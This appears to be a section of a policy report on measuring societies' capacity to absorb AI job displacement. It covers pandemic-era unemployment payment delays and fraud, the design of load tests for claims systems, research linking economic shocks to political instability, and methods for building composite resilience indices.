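A displaced clerk in a town with few vacancies needs her benefits to arrive before her savings run out. Suppose she qualifies for $400 a week, but the state takes ten weeks to approve her claim. She then receives $4,000 in back payments, so her income for the year and the income stabilisation coefficient are the same as if the state had paid on time. But if her savings covered only two weeks, she went eight weeks without money for rent or food.

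At least 6.2 million American workers waited a month or more for unemployment benefits in roughly the first year of the pandemic, according to the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General.

### Following an American claim in 2020

The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, opened unemployment benefits to the self-employed and some others, gave up to 13 more weeks to people who had used up their benefits, and added $600 to every weekly payment. States had to introduce all three changes while handling a surge of ordinary claims. *Unemployment Insurance* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes what happened in six states.

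A clerk who lost her job that week first had to file a claim, usually online. From March to May, the six states received 11 to 26 times as many ordinary claims as a year earlier. The website crashed for some claimants or locked them out. In Florida and Wyoming, some callers waited eight hours or more to speak to someone.

The state then had to check the claimant's identity. In Massachusetts, officials often discovered a false identity only in the fourth or fifth week of a claim, after they had started paying.

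Next, the state looked up her past wages in the reports that employers file every quarter. This works for a clerk on a payroll, but a freelance translator has no such record. Arizona and Massachusetts had to build separate systems for the self-employed because their existing ones could not handle the new rules.

If anything about the claim was unclear, such as whether the clerk had resigned, a caseworker had to decide. States struggled to expand this step quickly. Arizona normally trained these caseworkers for six to eight weeks and could cut that only to five. Florida nearly doubled its staff but could not keep up.

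The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) found the same problem in 12 states it studied closely. These states had an average of 816 benefit staff before the law passed and almost 3,000 by the end of July, about half of them contractors. But nationwide, claims had risen tenfold within two or three weeks.

On average, states made their first $600 payment 25 days after the law passed, their first payment to newly eligible people after 38 days, and their first payment for the extra weeks of benefits after 50 days. States that had finished modernising their computer systems started paying the newly eligible eight days sooner than states still planning to modernise, and started paying the extra weeks 15 days sooner, but they were no faster with the $600 payments. These are simple comparisons of averages, so differences in staffing or management may explain part of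 the gap.

### Why everyone got the same $600

Congress considered benefits that would replace a share of each worker's old wage. The Democrats' lead negotiator later recalled proposing this and said the Labor Secretary objected that states could not administer it, according to the Congressional Record (2020). Most Republican senators voted to cap benefits at a worker's previous earnings, but states said they would need six to eight months to set up the systems, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020).

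RAND's *Is the U.S. Stuck with a Fixed Add-On for Unemployment?* (2020) points out that states already calculated each claimant's average wage, so working out 85% of it would have been simple. RAND still judged a percentage top-up impractical. Congress instead chose a flat amount that, together with the usual state benefit, would replace the average worker's wage.

Few people earn exactly the average. A worker who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a $250 state benefit received $850 in total, or 170% of her old pay. Another who had earned $1,500 and qualified for $450 received $1,050, or 70%. A government that needs months to change a benefit formula has fewer policies to choose from in a crisis, so the time a change takes is worth measuring in advance.

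### How late the payments were

Under the federal standard, states should make at least 87% of first payments within 14 days, or within 21 days if they do not make claimants wait a week before benefits begin. The U.S. Department of Labor counts from the end of the first week for which the claimant is owed money. The early figures below come from NBC Chicago and are only roughly comparable with the later ones, because they use a 21-day limit for every state. The 2022 figure comes from the department's reform plan, *Building Resilience* (2025), and the rest come from the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*.

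| Period | First payments on time |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | 93% |
| Summer 2020 | About 50% |
| June 2021 | 62% |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 61% |
| Fiscal year 2023 | 69% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 74% |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 76% |

This measure counts a claim only once the state has paid it, so it leaves out claimants who gave up. Clearing a backlog also lowers the score. Suppose a state makes 1,000 first payments in a month, 900 of them on time, and scores 90%. If it does the same the next month but also pays 1,000 overdue claims from its backlog, its score falls to 45%, although twice as many people received money.

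The share of claims paid on time also doesn't show how long the other claimants waited. Georgia made half its payments within three weeks, but about 37,400 people waited more than 120 days for their first one, according to *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response*, a review of the state's labour department. Ohio took more than 70 days to process nearly half of its first payments, according to the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a federal oversight body. An analyst should therefore record how many people wait longer than 30, 70 and 120 days, including people whose claims are still unpaid.

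### Speed and fraud

GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a separate report on fraud, estimates that criminals and ineligible claimants fraudulently obtained $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits between April 2020 and May 2023, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. The Department of Labor thought the estimate was probably too high. By May 2023, states had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent overpayments and had recovered $1.2 billion, about 1% of the estimated fraud.

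Improper payments include honest mistakes and underpayments as well as fraud. The official estimate rose from about $8.0 billion in fiscal year 2020 to $78.1 billion in 2021, according to GAO testimony reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *House Education & Labor Subcommittee Issues Statement From GAO Director Costa*. Part of the increase may come from wider coverage, because the 2021 estimate included two of the emergency programmes.

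Haste contributed to the losses. Twenty of 50 states and territories that answered the Office of Inspector General's questions had skipped some required checks against other government records. States also waived the usual waiting week, which gave them less time to spot false claims, and at first they often had to accept self-employed people's own statements about their eligibility. The Department of Labor suspended its regular accuracy checks so that states could use the staff to process claims.

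Slow payment did not prevent fraud in the United States, which had long delays and heavy fraud at the same time. Old software and a shortage of trained staff contributed to both. Automatically checking claims against wage and identity records can take seconds, and it lets an agency pay most honest claimants quickly while stopping some false claims.

The trade-off is sharper when a check flags a claim for a person to review. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Reviewers then have 4,000 fraudulent claims and 4,750 honest ones to check, so more than half of the flagged claims are honest. If reviewers can clear 1,000 claims a week, the last claim will wait almost nine weeks.

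Paying first and checking later would spare honest claimants the wait, but an agency can recover money much more easily from a claimant with a known employer than from a thief using a stolen identity. It could therefore pay at once when identity and wages match, and set a short deadline for reviewing other claims. Analysts should report speed and accuracy together. Michigan's agency made 89% of first payments on time, which beats the federal standard, but 21% of its benefit spending was improper, more than twice the federal limit of 10%, according to Michigan Business Network.

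### Registries, digital identity and bank accounts

Outside the United States, many governments had to pay people who had never claimed a benefit before. Thailand asked online applicants for a national identity number and a few basic details, then checked the number against several government databases. It quickly approved applications from over half of the working-age population.

The Philippines could not do this. Its social registry, the list the government uses to decide which households need help, was out of date, and the country was still enrolling people in its digital identity system. Local officials had to collect data from 18 million households. The World Bank's *COVID-19 crisis showed future G2P payments should be digital. Here's why* reports that this delayed payments and produced duplicates, which made up at least 5% of the total.

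World Bank figures show a similar gap across countries. Countries with existing digital databases and trusted ways to share data reached an average of 51% of their populations with pandemic support, compared with 16% for countries that could not use databases or identity systems to check people who registered remotely. The underlying study, *The Role of Digital in the COVID-19 Social Assistance Response*, covers 178 programmes in 85 countries.

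The databases probably did not cause the whole gap. Countries with good databases also tend to have more money, more bank accounts and better-run public services. Governments chose how many people to help, and one that reached 16% of its population may have been aiming only at the poorest. The study's administrative data and case studies can show how databases helped in Thailand, but they cannot separate the databases' effect from these other differences.

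Coverage also does not show whether the money came on time, how much people received, or whether it went to the right people. *Digital Technology in Social Assistance Transfers for COVID-19 Relief* (2020) warned that there was little survey evidence from recipients and little information about who had received help wrongly or wrongly missed out. A fairer comparison would count the days until half of the people promised support had been paid, in countries with similar incomes that promised it to a similar share of people.

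A registry designed for poverty relief could miss many workers displaced by AI. If it uses last year's income, a newly unemployed accountant still looks well off. Governments preparing for displacement would need current payroll data and a way to send money to people who have never claimed benefits.

### Payment systems in 2026

American payment systems have not fully recovered from the pandemic, although unemployment has been low. In fiscal year 2025, states made 76.2% of first payments on time, and 13.1% of benefit spending was improper. The Department of Labor had temporarily lowered its timeliness target to 76% but restored the 87% standard for 2026.

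Some states are much slower. Rock's *‘Worse Than I’ve Ever Seen’* (2025) reported that New York paid 64% of eligible claimants within 21 days in the first half of 2025. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *Division of Employment Security First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up* found that 28% of first payments were late between July 2024 and November 2025.

Launching new software can make delays worse at first. After Massachusetts launched a modernised unemployment system, it fell far below the federal target of paying 93% of claimants within 35 days, according to News From The States. In October 2025, it paid only 49% within that time. CommonWealth Beacon's *Despite improvement, Mass. unemployment system remains one of the worst* reports that the figure had risen to 74% by December.

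In June 2026, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported that the Department of Labor had not finished its plan to transform the system or shown that it was measuring the performance of states' computer systems. Leftover pandemic money pays for identity checks in many states, and the department has asked Congress for $25 million to continue them when that money runs out. The department's first priority for fiscal year 2027 is preventing fraud and recovering improper payments.

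Britain pays most of its out-of-work support through Universal Credit, a monthly benefit that runs on one national system. New claimants normally wait about five weeks for their first payment, so hardly any first payments would meet the American standard. Claimants can request an advance and repay it from later payments. Employers report wages to the tax authority every payday, which gives officials more recent information than American quarterly records.

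The British government raised Universal Credit by £20 a week in April 2020, less than three weeks after announcing the increase. It did not raise several older benefits, partly because officials said their computer systems would take months to change.

### Indicators to collect before a shock

| Indicator | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First payments on time | Share paid within 21 days, plus the number still waiting | Clearing a backlog lowers the score |
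| Backlog per caseworker | Undecided claims divided by trained caseworkers | New staff decide fewer claims |
| Age of the payment system | Years since the agency last replaced its core software | A new system may be slower at first |
| Registry coverage | Share of adults whose identity, recent income and bank details the agency can use | Records may be out of date |
| Time to change a benefit rule | Days from the order to the first correct payment, measured in a trial | A simple change may be much faster than a complex one |

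Backlog per caseworker is more useful when converted into waiting time. If each caseworker has 120 undecided claims and can decide 40 a week, a new claimant will wait about three weeks. The age of a state's computer system alone is a weak indicator of whether it can handle a surge in claims. Many American states relied on software from the 1970s when the pandemic began. Arizona still used an old mainframe, but it could add capacity automatically because of lessons from the Great Recession.

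### How to run a load test

A load test sends invented claims through a copy of the payment system at several times the normal volume and records when delays begin. It should cover the whole process, including phone lines, employers' replies and decisions by caseworkers. A test of the website alone would miss a backlog of claims waiting for a person.

Suppose an agency normally receives 10,000 claims a week. Its software approves 70% of them, and caseworkers decide the other 3,000. Its 100 caseworkers can each decide 40 claims a week, or 4,000 in total. Other processing takes a week, so a claim that waits more than two weeks for a caseworker will miss the 21-day limit.

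The caseworkers can keep up until claims reach 1.33 times the normal level (4,000/3,000). Above that, the backlog grows every week. The last column assumes that the surge ends after eight weeks and the agency hires nobody.

| Claims, compared with normal | Claims needing a caseworker each week | Weekly growth in backlog | When new claims start to miss the limit | Time to clear the backlog after an eight-week surge |
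|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 3,000 | 0 | Never | – |
| 1.5 times | 4,500 | 500 | After 16 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 2 times | 6,000 | 2,000 | After 4 weeks | 16 weeks |
| 3 times | 9,000 | 5,000 | After 11 days | 40 weeks |
| 10 times | 30,000 | 26,000 | After 2 days | 4 years |

Once the claims that need a caseworker become late, only the 70% that are processed automatically are on time. If the agency trained another 100 caseworkers during the eight weeks, it could clear the backlog from a threefold surge in eight weeks instead of 40. A realistic test would also change a benefit rule halfway through and include some fraudulent claims, since both take up caseworkers' time.

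An AI shock would probably cause a smaller but longer surge in unemployment claims than the pandemic did. States received about 57 million new claims in 18 weeks of 2020, roughly 15 times the 2019 rate. In fiscal year 2025, they received 11.9 million. If every displaced worker filed one claim, the middle scenario by Korinek and colleagues would raise new claims to about 1.1 times normal. Their high scenario would raise them to about 1.5 times normal for three and a half years.

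At 1.5 times normal, the agency in the example would need only 13 more caseworkers. But delays would take four months to appear, and after a year without hiring, the wait for a caseworker would reach six and a half weeks. States can receive extra federal money when their workload exceeds what their basic grant covers. However, a national reserve that Congress set up for 2026 becomes available only if the Department of Labor projects more than 3,075,000 people claiming benefits in an average week, about 50% above the number it expected that year.

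The national multiple could also understate the load in a state with many clerical jobs. NELP suggests that a recession that speeds up AI displacement would test the system better. An agency should therefore test at least two cases: claims at 1.5 times normal for three years, and claims at ten times normal for eight weeks.

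## Measuring political stability and trust

A claimant who waits ten weeks for her benefits may fall behind on the rent and lose trust in the government. If enough people lose trust, the government may struggle to pass the next emergency budget. Political stability therefore has two roles in measuring shock absorption capacity. It may help a country respond to a shock, and any riots, collapsing coalitions and political violence that follow are part of the harm.

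Using the same stability score as both a predictor and an outcome makes the reasoning circular. If a country handles a crisis badly and riots follow, the score will make it seem that the country handled the crisis badly because it was prone to riots. The 2008–10 stability scores in the study of EU countries have this problem. Analysts should therefore use predictors from before the shock and outcomes from after it.

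### What the measures capture

The World Bank's political stability indicator combines several organisations' perceptions of the risk of political violence. The Bank publishes it once a year, with one score for each country. The long-used version sets the world average to zero every year, so a country's score could stay the same while the whole world became less stable.

In trust surveys, people say how far they trust their parliament or government, or whether they think most people can be trusted. Trust in government is different from trust in other people, and it often changes when a different party takes power, even if nothing else does. A national survey may also include too few people from the region that lost its jobs. With 1,000 respondents, the national margin of error is about three percentage points, but if only 50 of them live in that region, the margin there is about 14 points.

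*Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) measures unrest by counting events reported in *The New York Times*. It includes demonstrations of at least 100 people, and general strikes that involve at least 1,000 workers from more than one employer and target national policy. It adds these to riots, political assassinations and attempted revolutions, so a march by 200 people counts as much as an attempted coup. The total also depends on which events one American newspaper covered.

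They repeated part of the analysis with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news media around the world. GDELT has no minimum size for a protest, so it picks up smaller events, but its totals can also rise because more news is published online. A low count in either source does not prove that people are content. Ponticelli and Voth found a link between budget cuts and unrest only in democracies, perhaps because authoritarian governments suppress protest.

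Election results show how hard a country has become to govern. One measure is the probability that two randomly chosen members of parliament belong to different parties:

fragmentation = 1 − Σ *nᵢ*(*nᵢ* − 1)/[*N*(*N* − 1)],

where *nᵢ* is the number of seats party *i* holds and *N* is the total. A parliament of 100 split equally between two parties scores 0.51. One split 40, 30, 20 and 10 scores 0.71, and its government will probably need a coalition.

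### Import competition and American elections

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, tested whether the China trade shock changed American politics. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports using a similar method to the studies of local jobs. They then compared changes in voting, donations and television viewing across areas, after adjusting for region, industry, population and earlier presidential votes. The table compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

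| Outcome | Period | Difference in the change |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | 2002–10 | +2.6 points |
| Republican vote share, House of Representatives | 2002–10 | −0.5 points (not significant) |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | 2002–10 | +11.8 points |
| Republican vote share, presidential elections | 2000–16 | +1.0 point |
| Donations from left-leaning donors | 2002–10 | +35% |
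| Donations from right-leaning donors | 2002–10 | +23% |
| Fox News's share of cable news viewing | 2004–12 | +5.2 points |

Republicans won more seats without winning more votes overall. They seem to have gained votes in competitive districts and lost them in safe ones. An analyst who tracked only vote shares would have missed the change in who held power.

The estimate for seats is imprecise. Its 95% range runs from almost zero to about 23 points, and Autor and colleagues call their evidence as a whole "strong though not definitive". Conservative Republicans gained in counties with a white majority, while liberal Democrats gained in the other counties, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. The researchers point out that splitting the data this way makes false positives more likely, but the pattern suggests that the same economic shock can push different groups in opposite directions.

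Political effects can arrive years after job losses, so the timing of monitoring matters. China's export boom was largely over by 2008, but the balance of seats in exposed districts did not shift until the 2010 election. An evaluation after the 2008 election would have found no effect on which party won. Television viewing changed earlier, with about four-fifths of the eventual shift towards Fox News complete by 2008, so media habits may give some warning. Surveys of political beliefs suggested a similar shift, but too few people in each area had answered them to give precise results.

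Even the one-point effect on presidential voting could matter in a close election. In related research, the same team calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if the trade shock had been half as large. The calculation assumes that the shock affected the election only through local vote shares, an assumption the team regards as restrictive.

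### The radical right in western Europe

The pattern in western Europe was similar, at least on the right. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017), Colantone and Stanig examined 76 national elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007. They estimated how much Chinese imports had grown in the two years before each election, relative to the number of workers in each region, and compared districts in the same country at the same election.

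A region at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports had about 50 euros more of these imports per worker than a region at the 25th. This difference raised the vote for radical-right parties by about 0.7 percentage points, when their average share was 5%. That estimate uses Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the effect of China's growth. A simple comparison of regions gives only about 0.2 points, so the size of the estimated effect depends heavily on the method.

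In surveys of about 60,000 people, the shift toward voting for the radical right extended beyond factory workers to service and public-sector workers in exposed regions, whose work did not compete with Chinese goods. They may have been reacting to their town's decline or to a fear that they would lose their own jobs next. A study that followed only displaced workers would miss this change in how their neighbors voted.

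In a summary of the published article, Stanig and Colantone (2018) conclude that globalisation may not last unless governments compensate the people it harms. The research does not test that remedy. It compares districts within one country at one election, so it cannot show whether voters in countries with generous benefits reacted less.

### Why financial crises had larger effects than other recessions

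*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries from 1870 to 2014 to compare the years after banking crises with other years. Far-right parties averaged about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and 10% in the five years after. In a model that accounts for economic growth and inflation, their vote share rose to about 30% above its earlier level. Far-left parties did not make similar gains.

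Governing became harder too. After crises since the Second World War, the governing parties' vote share was 4.4 points lower than in normal years, and parliaments had about one extra party. The combined number of demonstrations, riots and general strikes rose from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to almost three afterwards, although the increase was not statistically significant in the postwar data alone. Most of the political effects faded within ten years.

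Funke and colleagues found little or no such reaction after ordinary recessions, and no comparable one after equally deep recessions without a banking crisis. One possible reason is that voters blame a banking crisis on people who profited from it and then received public money. AI displacement could provoke similar resentment if AI companies made large profits while their customers cut jobs.

This result can be consistent with the trade studies, in which no banks failed, because the crisis study compares whole countries and the trade studies compare places within them. A shift of several points in a few factory regions might hardly change a national total. If national politics change little after a recession, that is therefore weak evidence that politics changed little in the worst-hit regions.

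These results also depend on how researchers classify parties. For example, Funke and colleagues count Italy's Five Star Movement as far left, but another researcher might reasonably classify it as neither far left nor far right.

### Whether support softens the reaction

If lost income drives the political reaction, replacing the income should reduce that reaction. The best-known evidence for this concerns Trade Adjustment Assistance. Margalit (2011) used data on individual workplaces to study changes in the president's vote share. Job losses from foreign competition, especially from offshoring, reduced the president's vote share more than other job losses did. Between 2000 and 2004, this effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for the program's training and income support.

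But approval was not random. *Trade Competition and Worker Compensation* finds that when members of Congress criticise the programme, people in their districts become less likely to apply for and receive it. Districts with more approvals may therefore have differed politically from the start. The assistance could have softened the reaction, or it could have gone to places where the reaction would have been milder anyway.

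Some evidence from Europe supports this. Colantone and Stanig cite research by Swank and Betz on 83 elections in 16 countries in the 1980s and 1990s. Radical-right parties did better in countries more open to trade, but the link was weaker where the welfare state covered the whole population. Countries with such welfare states also differ from the others in many other ways, including their party systems.

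Ponticelli and Voth examined how government spending cuts affected unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. When spending was rising, the average country had fewer than 1.4 incidents of unrest a year. When spending fell by more than 3% of GDP, it had 2.7, and when spending fell by 5% or more, it had about four. Tax rises had little effect on unrest.

A recession can cause both spending cuts and protests, so the researchers also estimated the effect of cuts that they could predict from what neighbouring countries had done the year before. For a cut of 2.5% of GDP, the estimate is 0.16 extra incidents per ten million people using the plain comparison and 1.7 using the method based on neighbours. In a country of 60 million, that is about one extra incident a year by the first method and ten by the second.

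The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The plain figure may be too low because governments avoid cuts when protests already seem likely. The larger figure may be too high because neighbours' cuts can affect a country in other ways, such as by reducing its exports. The researchers adjusted for neighbours' growth, but in their fullest version the neighbours' cuts were only a moderately strong predictor, which makes the result less reliable.

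*Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019) used results from all UK elections since 2000 and surveys that followed the same people over time. People and places more exposed to the welfare cuts that began in 2010 moved further towards the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the EU. According to Equally Ours' summary of an early version, which has the same title, the cuts cost £914 a year per working-age adult in Blackpool and £177 in the City of London. In a district with average cuts, UKIP's vote was 3.6 points higher in the 2014 European election and 11.6 points higher in the last local elections before the 2016 referendum.

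Fetzer concluded that Remain might have won without austerity. In LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), he estimated that protest votes caused by austerity made up 6 to 11 of Leave's 52 percentage points. Even at the low estimate, if those voters had stayed at home, Remain would have won by 48 to 46.

That is a very large effect for one set of policies. The cuts were deepest in poor areas because more people there claimed benefits, and those areas might have turned to UKIP after 2010 for other reasons, such as immigration or long economic decline. Comparing the same places and people over time removes fixed differences between them, but not influences that grew stronger at the same time as the cuts. The study gives good reason to think the cuts increased support for UKIP, but the claim that they decided the referendum is much less certain.

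Gingrich's *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019) found that people in occupations exposed to automation were more likely to support right-wing populist parties, and that higher welfare spending did not reliably weaken that tendency.

### Why the results conflict

Cutting support may provoke more anger than providing it prevents. The British study and the work on unrest both concern cuts to support people already had. Gingrich compares how much governments spend, and voters may hardly notice that their country spends more than its neighbour. If this is right, keeping existing benefits during an AI shock would be politically safer than relying on new ones to win people back.

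The studies also measure different outcomes: Margalit measured votes against the president, and Gingrich measured support for populists. Ponticelli and Voth cite research in which governments usually did not lose votes after austerity. Britain's Conservatives, for instance, won the 2015 election after five years of cuts, but UKIP's vote also rose. An analyst who checked only whether the government survived would have concluded that the cuts caused no political backlash.

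Money may also not make up for everything a worker loses. A clerk who has run an office for 20 years loses her standing among colleagues and her sense that her skills are useful, even if benefits replace her whole wage. Autor and colleagues discuss theories in which economic shocks make people identify more with a nation or ethnic group and less with a class. People who identify mainly with a nation may then want less immigration or trade, and even want less redistribution. Politicians can strengthen such feelings to win votes.

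Colantone and Stanig (2018), in *The Economic Determinants of the "Cultural Backlash"*, link regional exposure to Chinese imports with people's attitudes in the same 15 countries. They argue that cultural resentment has partly economic causes. Evidence that voters care about identity therefore does not show that job losses were unimportant.

Competition for public money could produce similar voting patterns without any change in identity. When a town has more claimants and less tax revenue, each group may back the politicians it expects to protect its share. Autor and colleagues could not definitively separate the two explanations. Larger budgets should help if competition for money matters more, whereas restoring lost status would require new jobs that people respect.

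Voters may also doubt that compensation will last. Colantone and Stanig point out that politicians can promise compensation to win support for open trade and then break the promise, and that governments struggle to tax capital that can move abroad. A worker who expects benefits to shrink has reason to prefer a party that promises to stop the job losses.

A stronger test would use support that people receive partly by chance. Researchers could use the almost random assignment of investigators to applications for trade assistance, as Hyman did for earnings, to compare the later political views of workers whose applications succeeded and failed. Ballots are secret, so the researchers would need surveys or party registrations.

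### Trust as both cause and effect of good policy

Scandinavian countries have high trust and generous benefits, but that alone doesn't show whether either caused the other. Trust in the state may make people more willing to pay for unemployment insurance, or receiving benefits on time may lead people to trust the state. Both could also result from low corruption or a long period of prosperity. Trust predicted infections during the pandemic, but that correlation doesn't show that trust affected them.

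A bad response can also make the next one harder. Funke and colleagues found that in the years after postwar financial crises, a government vote share 14.5 points lower was associated with about one extra government crisis every three years. This doesn't show that weak governments cause crises, because the estimate rests on only 106 observations and a crisis may also lower a government's vote share. But it is consistent with a pattern in which a shock divides parliament, which then responds slowly to the continuing losses.

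To separate these effects, researchers need to measure trust before the shock and then survey the same people several times. They can then compare displaced workers whose benefits arrive late with those whose benefits arrive on time, which would be more informative for a government than a national average. If trust falls only in the late group, poor service is a likely cause. If it falls equally in both groups, the job loss itself or national politics may matter more.

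### Fear of AI and loss of work

Far more people fear losing work to AI than have lost it. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. National data had shown no clear sign of such losses by mid-2026.

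These answers are about the country, not the respondent's own job, and they don't show how anyone would vote. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2022) describes three experiments that tested whether such beliefs change American workers' political preferences. Information about automation convinced people that it threatened American jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments predate the current wave of generative AI, and reading about a threat is much milder than watching colleagues lose their jobs.

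Fear of a loss can still have political effects before the loss occurs. In France in 1995, strikes and protests surged just after the prime minister presented an austerity plan to parliament. In Italy in 1994, protests against the next year's cuts peaked before the cuts took effect. But unions and parties organised these protests around a specific government plan. A general worry about AI gives people no comparable date or target, though a large employer's announcement of AI layoffs might provide one.

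The political response to actual AI job losses could be weaker than the response to trade. Voters in Margalit's study could blame foreign competition, but workers replaced by software in a local office would have no obvious foreign culprit. Autor and colleagues also suggest that trade had strong political effects because its damage was so concentrated. But the response to AI could also be stronger, because AI could affect workers in many more places, including well-connected professionals who are used to being heard. No past shock shows which of these differences would matter more.

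A survey should therefore ask separately whether people have lost a job in the past year, whether they expect to lose one in the next, and what they think the cause was or would be. Few respondents will have lost work to AI. If 3% of 10,000 respondents had lost a job and a tenth of those blamed AI, that would leave only 30 people, too few to compare regions or parties. To reach more people who have lost jobs, researchers could draw an extra sample from benefit records and ask the same questions. What people blame is politically informative even when they are wrong about the cause.

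### What to track, and how often

| Indicator | How often | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government, parliament and the benefit office, asked of the same people each time | Every three months, with larger samples in exposed regions | Whether distrust is deserved |
| Fear of job loss and actual job loss, as separate questions | Every three months | How many jobs AI will remove |
| Protests, riots and strikes, with the number of participants | Weekly | What people who stay at home think |
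| Political violence, threats against officials and refusals to accept election results | Continuously | A reliable trend, if events are rare |
| Local turnout, vote shares and seats, matched with job losses | After every election | Why people voted as they did |
| Parliamentary fragmentation and the government's majority | After every election or change of government | Whether parties can cooperate in a crisis |
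| World Bank political stability score | Yearly | Differences within a country, or sudden change |

The baseline should cover several years before job losses rise, because many regions that later turned against mainstream parties were already moving that way. Analysts also need to keep following regions for years after the losses stop.

A vote for a radical party is not in itself a breakdown of order, and an official body that scored it as harm would be taking sides. Electoral volatility avoids this problem. It is half the sum of the changes in each party's vote share, ignoring whether they are rises or falls:

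volatility = ½ Σ |Δ*vᵢ*|.

If one party falls from 40% to 30% of the vote, another falls from 40% to 35%, and a new party takes the 15% they lost, volatility is 15%. The figure is the same whether the new party is moderate or extreme. An analyst should treat high volatility as a reason to investigate, and reserve "instability" for violence, intimidation or a government that can no longer pass a budget.

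## Combining the measures: index or stress test

A government that has measured its benefits, budget, training places and claims system has four results in different units, which it can combine in two ways. A composite index converts each result into a score and adds the scores. A stress test keeps the original units and follows one hypothetical wave of job losses through all four systems.

### How to build an index

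Building an index takes four steps: choosing indicators, putting them on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. Decisions at each step can change how societies rank.

Jawad and Sala-i-Martin (2025), in *A Framework for a Comprehensive National Future Readiness Index*, give the worst country 1 and the best 100 on each indicator, and place the others in between:

score = 1 + 99 × (*x* − min)/(max − min),

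where *x* is the country's value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of any country. If a low value is better, as with public debt, the top of the fraction becomes max − *x*.

Each score therefore depends on which other countries are in the index. Suppose three countries have debts of 40%, 60% and 100% of GDP. The third scores 1. If a fourth country with debt of 240% joins, the third country's score rises to 70, although its debt has not changed. Its gap with the second country shrinks from 66 points to 20, so debt now counts for less in comparing the two. Analysts can reduce this problem by capping extreme values or using z-scores.

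An index that applies equal weights at every level can still weight individual indicators very unequally, depending on how it groups them. Jawad and Sala-i-Martin give equal weight to six elements, to the groups within each element, and to the indicators within each group. Unemployment benefits share a group with eight other indicators, so they count for 0.5% of the total (1/6 × 1/4 × 1/9). Visa-free travel for citizens is in a group of three and counts for 1.1%. Financial literacy is the only indicator in its group and counts for 4.2%, nine times as much as unemployment benefits. The list of indicators is preliminary, but any index with nested groups can have this problem.

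The last step is adding the scores. The table compares two invented countries.

| Country | Benefit rules | Public finances | Claims processing | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root, which penalises a very low score. Country A scores higher than country B on the arithmetic mean but lower on the geometric mean and the minimum. A's lead on the arithmetic mean disappears if claims processing is weighted at more than 37.5% of the total instead of a third.

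The method also affects what a government would fix first. In country A, raising any score by 0.1 adds 0.03 to the arithmetic mean. With the geometric mean, raising the claims processing score from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.11, but raising the benefit rules score from 0.9 to 1.0 adds less than 0.02.

### When one strong capacity makes up for a weak one

Savings and benefits can both pay the rent, so a household with plenty of one can manage with less of the other, and it makes sense to add them. But a generous benefit cannot make up for a claims system that pays months late, and a training course is of little use without vacancies to fill afterwards. Capacities like these work only in combination, so the geometric mean or the minimum is a suitable way to combine their scores.

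Fiscal space can substitute for some capacities but not others. A government with low debt can make up for weak automatic benefits with emergency payments, but only if it can deliver them. An index could therefore add up the capacities that can replace each other, then take the geometric mean of the group totals.

Both alternatives to the arithmetic mean have flaws. The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and it does not work with z-scores, which can be negative. The minimum does not reflect improvements outside the weakest area, and one bad measurement can determine the result.

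### Existing indices and dashboards

None of the main tools was built specifically to measure how a country would absorb rapid job loss.

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework by Gandhi and colleagues covers cyber, chemical and biological attacks that use AI. Its three categories and some of its general indicators, such as tax revenue and the impartiality of public officials, could also be applied to job loss. Most of its other indicators, such as medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install security updates, could not be applied this way.

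Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data. They did not calculate a total score, and they found it hard to say whether Australia's results were good enough because they had no ideal level or comparable figures for other countries. The individual indicators were still useful. For example, an international cybersecurity index put Australia in its top tier, but only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024.

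The EU's resilience dashboards also don't combine their indicators into a total score. The Joint Research Centre's *Prototype dashboard for monitoring the social and economic dimension of resilience* (2020) includes several indicators relevant to job loss, such as household saving, social spending, active labour market policies and the share of people who could not pay an unexpected bill. It leaves out public debt and how fast benefits arrive. A country's cell is dark blue if its value is at least one standard deviation better than the EU average for 2007–19, and yellow if it is at least one standard deviation worse. The Joint Research Centre warns that one extreme value can reveal a bottleneck even when a country does well on everything else.

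*The Economic Resilience Index* (Hafele, Bertram and colleagues, 2023) reports that the later dashboards have about 120 indicators in four areas, including 34 social and economic ones, and do cover government debt. Some of the prototype's indicators came from the study of how EU countries came through the 2008 crisis. Those indicators have therefore been tested against one past shock, but it is the same shock that researchers used to choose them.

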